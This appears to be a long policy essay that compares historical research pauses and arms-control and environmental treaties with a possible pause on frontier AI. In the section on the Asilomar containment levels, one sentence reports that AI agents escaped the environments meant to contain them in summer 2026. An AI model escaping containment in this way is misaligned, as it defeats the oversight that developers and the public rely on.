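Strict bans can also block treatments that their drafters never considered. In 1997 Cook-Deegan gave the example of a woman with a disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Doctors can move the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Any daughter could pass the change on to her own children, so some laws forbade the procedure, though it harms nobody in an obvious way. A country can relax such a ban for one use without giving it up altogether, as Britain did when it legalised a version of the technique in 2015. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight children conceived this way.

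### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria do not exist yet, and scientists are trying to prevent the dangerous experiment of creating them. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report, that a mirror bacterium might spread without much resistance. The immune system recognises germs partly by the shape of their molecules and could fail to detect mirror ones. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect a mirror bacterium either. It would have less food, since many nutrients would be the wrong shape for it, but it could live on nutrients that are identical to their mirror images.

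The danger from mirror bacteria is still mostly inferred. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026) reports that British government advisers think the reversed structure might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells. The scientists who issued the warning estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

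According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of the scientists who raised the alarm had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. The group asked other researchers to do the same and funders to declare that they would not fund such work. Scientists have since held meetings in several countries, most recently in Singapore in September 2026, and the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers have also issued a warning. No government seems to have turned these pledges and recommendations into a binding rule specifically against mirror life.

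It is hard to decide how early to stop. Companies already use individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would make such molecules much cheaper to produce but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Some scientists want to stop before anyone builds one, while others think this would sacrifice useful research to prevent a distant danger. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* points out that there is no established way to decide which experiments to restrict. The Straits Times article suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which might help suppliers notice someone who ignores the scientists' agreement.

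### Which pauses held

| Pause | Length | Who could punish a violation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 7 months | Nobody, apart from colleagues | No known violation |
| Bird flu, 2012 | 1 year | Nobody, apart from colleagues | No known violation, and the research resumed |
| US virus funding, 2014 | 3 years and 2 months | The government, by withholding grants | Grants stopped, with many exemptions |
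| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | No end date | National authorities, where a law applied | At least three births |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Until there is strong evidence of safety | Nobody yet | Not yet technically possible |

The two voluntary pauses that held were short and covered a few laboratories, which made them easier to keep. If each laboratory independently has a probability *p* of breaking a pause in any year, the chance that *n* laboratories all keep to it for *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*). With *p* at 1%, 20 laboratories would have an 89% chance of getting through seven months. A hundred laboratories would have a 5% chance of getting through three years, roughly the time between the 2015 summit and He's announcement. These numbers are invented, but they show that one breach in three years does not mean that most scientists ignored the norm.

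How much a single breach matters depends on the danger. He Jiankui's embryo editing harmed or endangered three children, but the prohibition survived. A mirror bacterium that escaped and spread might be impossible to eradicate, so a pause could fail even if 99 out of 100 laboratories respected it. A pause on mirror bacteria therefore depends on suppliers and governments making a breach difficult, as well as on scientists disapproving of it.

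The temptation to break restrictions also grows with time. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the recombinant DNA rules more often if the NIH had made them more burdensome or failed to revise them. He compares a temporary pause to racing drivers holding their positions for "a few laps under the caution flag", which is much easier than accepting a permanent limit on the engine.

### How well the comparison with AI holds

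As with recombinant DNA, few organisations work at the frontier of AI. By the same formula, five companies that each had a 1% yearly chance of defecting would have a 98% chance of completing a six-month pause. If the yearly chance were 50%, this would fall to 18%. So the main obstacle is the companies' incentives rather than their number. Biologists in 1974 gave up one line of work and carried on with others. An AI company that stops training gives up its next product but still has to pay for staff and data centres.

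When Grace compared the cases in 2015, she thought AI was at a disadvantage because few leading AI researchers were worried, whereas the 1974 letter came from the most eminent molecular biologists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of AI companies now warn about AI. But Berg's committee asked its readers to join it in stopping, and its members did stop. The heads of AI companies have mostly asked for a slowdown while continuing to train models, apart from short pauses after accidents.

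AI companies also lack a shared funder like the NIH. Most of their money comes from private investors and customers, who have little reason to withhold it for the sake of caution. Governments could get similar leverage by controlling the supply of advanced chips, which very few manufacturers make. Such controls would resemble the screening of DNA orders more than an agreement among scientists, and they could apply even to a company that refused to take part.

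Mirror bacteria look like the closest parallel to superintelligence, because both are still hypothetical and a single release could be irreversible. But mirror bacteria are easier to give up, because most of the benefits of mirror biology come from molecules that cannot reproduce. In AI, the steps towards superintelligence are themselves valuable products, and each one makes the next easier to build.

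The Asilomar system of containment levels has already influenced AI companies. Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on those for biological laboratories. The comparison is less reassuring now than it was in 2023. After 1976, researchers working under containment found little danger and relaxed the rules. In the summer of 2026, AI agents got out of the environments meant to contain them. An NIH committee that saw comparable results in 1976 would have had good reason to tighten its guidelines or ban more experiments. Grace could not tell whether the scientists at Asilomar would have accepted a much longer halt if the evidence had shown their research to be dangerous.

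## Treaties on nuclear tests, biological weapons and autonomous weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union lacked the trust that mostly existed among biologists who paused their research, but neither tested a nuclear weapon between early November 1958 and the end of August 1961. Since then, rival states have renounced biological weapons and most nuclear tests by treaty. Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, have so far produced no binding rule. In each case, governments had to judge whether they would detect cheating and how much undetected cheating would hurt them.

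### Fallout and Pauling's petition

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The blast was 15 megatons, about two and a half times what the designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on nearby islanders and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing, and more than 30 million Japanese people signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

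Fallout also reached people who lived far from any test site. Open-air tests spread strontium-90, which cows eat with grass and children take in with milk. The body stores it in bones and teeth, much as it stores calcium. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure the strontium-90 in them. They found that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much as children born in 1950.

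In May 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling, who already had a Nobel Prize, drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, as a first step towards disarmament. He gave it to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists, a number that later passed 11,000. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded that he name the people who had helped him collect the signatures, and he refused.

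### The moratorium of 1958–1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if the West did. The United States and Britain completed their own tests before stopping. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 land-based monitoring posts and some ships could detect explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third the force of the Hiroshima bomb. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when treaty talks would begin. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November and then stopped too.

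The three governments signed no agreement to stop testing. Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume from the start of 1960, but it did not do so that year. France tested its first bomb in February 1960. In August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume. It tested on 1 September and exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, at the end of October. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the 1 September test, but took until April 1962 to prepare a series of atmospheric tests.

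The Arms Control Association, an American research group, counts these tests by all countries:

| Year | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 55 | 116 | 0 | 3 | 71 | 178 | 50 |

These figures closely resemble the rebound that critics of an AI pause predict. Governments hurried to test before the moratorium and caught up after it. From 1959 to 1962 they averaged 63 tests a year, more than in 1957. The Soviet Union evidently prepared its tests while still observing the moratorium, which gave it a head start. However, the Berlin crisis might have caused a burst of testing in 1961 even without a moratorium.

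### Why the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests

A nuclear test in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away. The United States detected the first Soviet test this way in 1949. But an underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering two or three inspections a year, while the Americans wanted seven.

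A calculation shows why they argued over such small numbers. Suppose a country has 100 ambiguous tremors a year, ten of which are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one secret test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Real inspectors could improve these odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Khrushchev, however, suspected that inspectors would use their visits to spy.

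The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. After ten days of talks in Moscow in July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. None of the three tested in the atmosphere again. France, which did not sign, continued atmospheric tests until 1974, and China, which tested its first bomb in 1964, continued them until 1980.

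The treaty worked as a public health measure. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at about 0.11 millisieverts a year, roughly a twentieth of natural background radiation, and had fallen to about 0.005 by 2000. The peak came mostly from the many tests in 1961 and 1962, and the dose would have fallen somewhat after any slower year, but only an end to large atmospheric tests could keep it low.

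The treaty did much less to restrain the arms race. States carried out about 600 tests up to the end of 1963, or 32 a year, and more than 1,400 over the next 33 years, or about 44 a year. Nearly all of the later tests were underground. The global warhead stockpile roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in 1986. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a short history by an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons, credits protests about health with bringing about the treaty but notes that the nuclear states kept testing underground to develop new weapons. Moving the tests underground also made it harder to keep the public interested, and the large protest movement of the early 1960s shrank.

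### What the petitions achieved

The historian Lawrence Wittner argues in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) that public pressure pushed reluctant governments into both the moratorium and the treaty. There is good evidence for this from inside those governments. In August 1958 Eisenhower told advisers that world opinion was more powerful than thermonuclear weapons in obliging the United States to follow certain policies. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Pauling and two campaign groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace, most of the credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty.

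Other historians put more weight on relations between the great powers. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, and after years of deadlock they agreed on a treaty within ten months. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats the test ban as part of a broader settlement that kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Kennedy also hoped a ban would hold back China's nuclear program.

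The treaty banned the tests that caused fallout, as one would expect if governments were responding to protesters, but those were also the tests that each side could detect without inspectors. Its terms therefore do not settle the argument. Public pressure is a more convincing explanation for the 1958 moratorium, which came before the missile crisis and before anyone had built the monitoring network. It explains the timing of the 1963 treaty much less well, since the protests had failed to stop either government from testing in 1961 and 1962.

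Campaigners did help Kennedy with the Senate, where he needed two-thirds of the votes. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had helped found SANE and carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, organised a citizens' committee to win over the public. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. On the day the treaty took effect in October 1963, the Nobel committee announced that Pauling had won the 1962 Peace Prize.

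### A test ban that never took effect

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, so the decline in testing began before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Countries negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where a single country could block agreement, and India did. According to IPPNW, supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote.

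That vote could not bring the treaty into force, because 44 named countries have to ratify it first. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because opponents thought other countries could hide small tests.

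Even so, governments have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before. The last declared test was North Korea's in 2017. The end of the Cold War and better computer simulations explain part of the decline. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 despite the new treaty. The large powers also have their own reasons for restraint. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, and to use their own tests to catch up. The United States has carried out over 1,000 tests and China about 45, so the United States has less to learn from another one.

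The treaty is not in force, but its monitoring network already operates. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that runs it, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that more than 90% of its 337 planned stations and laboratories were ready. Russia still operates the 32 on its territory and sends the data to Vienna. Floyd writes in an opinion article, *Less testing was a choice*, that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it detected every test North Korea declared. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect, so for now they can only rehearse, as about 250 experts did in Namibia.

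A country could try to hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. If the cavity weakened the signal 50-fold, a 5-kiloton explosion would look like one of 100 tonnes, well below the level Floyd gives. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives, meant to make such "decoupled" tests easier to spot. The United States accuses China of carrying out a decoupled test in June 2020. China calls the claim completely unfounded and a pretext for new American tests, according to Thanh Niên's *Mỹ thử nghiệm nổ ngầm dưới lòng đất với mục đích gì?*. IPPNW's claim that every signatory complies with the treaty is therefore in dispute.

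The restraint looked less secure in 2026 than it had for years. In late 2025 President Trump ordered officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he gave the order to a department that does not test warheads, and that later statements by officials did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Either government could test underground without breaking a treaty in force.

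### Biological weapons without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969 without waiting for a treaty or for the Soviet Union to do the same. About 5,000 scientists had signed a petition to President Johnson in 1967 calling for a change of policy. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who helped to organise it, later lobbied Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. But the weapons also had limited military value to the United States, because germs act slowly, can drift back over the attacker's own troops, and add little to the deterrent of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. American officials also worried that poorer countries would copy a weapon that could kill huge numbers at low cost.

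The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins except in types and quantities suited to peaceful or protective purposes. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government rejected inspections, and the United States accepted a treaty without them partly because it had already given up its biological weapons.

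The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. It created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines, to develop new weapons alongside the army's own laboratories. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which prepared to produce smallpox and plague in large quantities. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention didn't provide for inspections, so the Americans had no good way to convince them otherwise.

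In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a large Soviet city, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Meselson found the Soviet explanation plausible. Outsiders argued about the cause for 13 years, until President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then went to the city with colleagues and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from defectors, the first of whom, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989.

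A ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, and a plant can clean the tanks in a few hours. From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection was reasonable, though even unreliable inspections would have made a programme as large as the Soviet one riskier to run.

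A ban that nobody can verify mainly restrains governments that already intend to comply. The United States could accept such a ban on biological weapons because its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. Some people expect that superintelligence would let a single cheat gain control of the world, and a state that believed this could not accept a ban it had no way to verify.

### What the convention still achieved

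The United States destroyed its biological weapons between 1971 and 1973, more because of Nixon's decision than because of the convention, but the convention made it harder for a later president to reverse that decision. Nearly every country has joined, and none openly claims a right to have such weapons. Many have made it a crime for their citizens to develop them.

The ban also allowed the American and British governments to confront Mikhail Gorbachev with a treaty violation after Pasechnik's revelations, and in 1992 Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive work. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's facilities, but the visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The US State Department still accuses Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes.

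Armies have hardly used biological weapons since 1972. The convention may have helped, but the weapons' military drawbacks, which made it easy for Nixon to give them up, may have helped too. Iraq had signed the convention but not yet ratified it when it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War. It did not use them, probably because it feared retaliation.

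### The researchers' letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute published its first letter on weapons in July 2015, eight years before its letter on pausing AI. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". Over a thousand AI and robotics researchers had signed by the launch, including Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, as had Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories feared an arms race that would make such weapons as cheap and common as Kalashnikov rifles, and compared themselves to the biologists and chemists who had supported bans on weapons based on their own fields.

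The UN talks began before the letter. Campaign groups launched Stop Killer Robots in 2013, and governments first discussed the weapons in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. In 1995 its members had banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army used them in war, so campaigners had some reason for optimism. A formal group of government experts began work in 2017, but members failed to agree on negotiations at a conference in 2021.

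In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee asked governments to conclude a binding agreement by 2026, as Computer Weekly reported. The General Assembly then passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of the next three years:

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
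| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The Stop Killer Robots campaign said the first resolution showed that states saw a need for action. But these resolutions are not binding, and their wording was mild. *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (Human Rights Watch, 2024) reports that the 2024 text did not order negotiations because a few states, above all the United States, strongly opposed doing so. The text added informal consultations in New York, which *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) describes as an attempt to advance slow talks. A year later the United States voted against that year's resolution, together with Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea, while China abstained (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*).

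### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The government experts finished their work in September 2026. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The United States and Russia had weakened the text before it was agreed. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, citing the *Washington Post* and Human Rights Watch, reports that the text lost its references to the weapons' design and development, to ethics, and to whether the weapons' behaviour is predictable, reliable and explainable.

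The review conference of the convention opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding instrument. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through the last days. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but he gives enough detail to show how the consensus rule worked:

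1. By Thursday evening, the main parts of a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" was one alternative to "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon the text called for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand.
3. That night the protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
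4. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft said that states would negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the quoted words and to "negotiate".
5. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The final mandate gives the experts two years. They can recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations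 agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). States did not meet Guterres's target of a treaty by the end of 2026.

### Consensus and current wars

The convention has 128 members, and any one of them can block a decision. If each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the proposal would pass only 28% of the time. In practice, the objections come from the countries with the most to lose, which is worse for a treaty. Members have agreed on only one new protocol since the 1990s, a 2003 agreement on clearing up unexploded munitions.

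The consensus rule is one obstacle, and limited support for a binding treaty is another. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. RBC-Ukraine, relaying *The Guardian*, adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement. Of these six, only Turkey had opposed the General Assembly's 2025 resolution or abstained, so the large majorities in New York made support for a treaty look greater than it was. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia deliberately wasted time while the American delegation looked for wording everyone could accept. That account is less critical of the United States than Løvold's, although the Americans had suggested taking five years to agree on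 a mandate.

Autonomy has also become more useful to armies since 2015. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish its attack alone still works when the link fails, so each side has a strong reason to remove the human from the last stage. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) links the demand for a treaty to the spread of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars. Those wars have made the subject urgent, but a treaty would now require governments to give up a weapon they have. Blinding lasers were much easier to ban because no army depended on them.

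Verification would also be difficult. The same drone can wait for a human's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and an army could change the setting after the inspectors had left. Checking compliance with a rule on how weapons are used would require battle records, captured weapons and witnesses. A ban on weapons with no means of human control would be easier to check, because inspectors could at least look for the controls.

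Supporters of a treaty can negotiate it outside the convention, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s and those against cluster munitions did a decade later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said in Geneva that states can agree a treaty in 15 months, about as long as the cluster munitions treaty took. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The landmine treaty still cut the trade in mines and led its members to destroy tens of millions of them. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states announced in 2025 that they were leaving it because they feared Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers would also face withdrawals by members who feared a country outside it, probably sooner.

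### Whether the campaign changed norms

Supporters claim that the campaign has changed what governments consider acceptable, even without a treaty. Human Rights Watch points out that the weakened September text still recognises human judgement and control as necessary to obey the laws of war. It also notes that 76 countries had by then backed negotiations on binding rules. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate. Few governments now argue openly that machines should decide on their own whom to kill. At the November conference, the United States said that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control.

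The campaign probably had little to do with some of this agreement. The Pentagon's rule that commanders must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force dates from November 2012, only a month after campaign groups formed Stop Killer Robots and five months before they launched it publicly. Countries also agree less when the wording is more demanding. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

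The campaign had a clearer effect on companies and researchers, at least for a time. In 2018 Google DeepMind signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. The same year, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

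## Restrictions on CFCs, nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Governments have also restricted products that companies sold, or hoped to sell, to ordinary customers. Few people now regret the phase-out of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Closures of nuclear plants and barriers to genetically modified (GM) crops are more controversial, and some economists think they have caused many more deaths than they prevented.

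### From a hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) do not burn and hardly react with anything, so manufacturers used them in aerosol cans, refrigerators and foams. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was a danger. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom and can then destroy more ozone. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

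Nobody had yet measured any damage, but American shoppers began to avoid aerosols, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. The European Community, which had a large CFC industry, agreed only to a 30% cut in aerosol use. World CFC production fell for several years, but other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s production was close to its 1974 level again.

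In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to cutting CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed on 16 September 1987 and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. At the time, scientists had not proved that CFCs caused the hole. As the evidence improved, governments agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

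DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long opposed regulation. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, which a ban would create. The first substitutes, HCFCs, damaged ozone less, and the next, HFCs, did not damage it at all. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to cut them too. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), this should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100.

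Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade in CFCs with non-members, to stop countries from staying out and selling CFCs to everyone else. The more countries joined, the more markets an outsider lost. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer countries have since paid more than $4 billion to help them convert their factories. China and India joined only after governments had agreed on the payments. Every country has now ratified the protocol.

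The United States also had good reason to act even if no other country did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and, even if it made them alone, bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths. An AI company that pauses alone can't count on a similar benefit, because its rivals can still build the dangerous system.

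Cheating is also easier to detect with CFCs, because the gas ends up in air that anyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figure reported in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The atmosphere is responding much more slowly because some CFCs last for a century. Over Antarctica, the concentration of these substances has fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to a 2022 scientific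 assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (NOAA, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, 2026).

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) reports that the greatest loss of ozone in 2025 was 36.7 million tons, over a quarter below the average for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles and was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around the pole. In The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), the NASA scientist Paul Newman says that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles (10–19%) larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at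 the peak they reached in 2000.

The long-term benefit is far greater. In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

The protocol exempts substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions from these uses are slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

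### Deaths from closing nuclear plants

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and decided to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023.

Closing a nuclear plant can cause deaths if coal replaces it, because burning coal releases fine particles that enter the lungs and bloodstream and cause heart attacks and strokes. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2022) uses hourly data on power plant operation and a machine-learning model to predict which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It finds that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, at a cost to society of €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution.

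The study is better known for an earlier, higher estimate. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), a version with the same title, put the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quoted that version's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year and said the closures had killed thousands. The published cost estimate is lower, so 1,100 may be too high.

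Supporters of the phase-out reply that it removed the risk of a disaster. Jarvis and colleagues think policymakers would have to greatly overestimate that risk to consider the closures worthwhile, and a rough calculation supports them. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that contaminated large areas. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident in a thousand years. The Japanese government expects Fukushima to cost about $200 billion, so closing ten reactors would avoid an average of roughly $0.2 billion a year in accident costs. To justify closures that cost even €3 billion a year, the average accident would have to cost €3 trillion. A 2011 study for Germany's renewable energy association put the worst case at about €6 trillion, but few accidents would come close to that.

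Waste is a weaker reason for closing plants early. Germany already needs a permanent storage site for its existing waste, and closing reactors only reduces how much the site must hold.

The choice of comparison is open to more serious criticism. Jarvis and colleagues compare what happened with a Germany that kept its reactors running, but a 2002 law had already limited the reactors' lifetimes, and the government had extended them only in 2010. Under the 2002 law, most would have closed by the early 2020s anyway. The phase-out may also have strengthened political support for wind and solar power. And the government could have closed coal plants first, so some of the deaths result from the order of the closures rather than from giving up nuclear power.

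Japan stopped all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident and burned more imported fuel. Electricity prices rose, by much more in some regions than in others. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, estimated how much the higher prices reduced energy use and how that affected deaths. They found that deaths increased in very cold weather, when people who heat their homes less are more likely to die, partly because cold raises blood pressure.

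*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the published article, claimed that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident itself. It estimated that they caused 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. In a brief on the study, the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, compares this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Those two figures add up to 1,362, slightly more than the estimate for the cities, so the claim depends on extrapolating to the rest of the country. The published article's abstract omits the claim.

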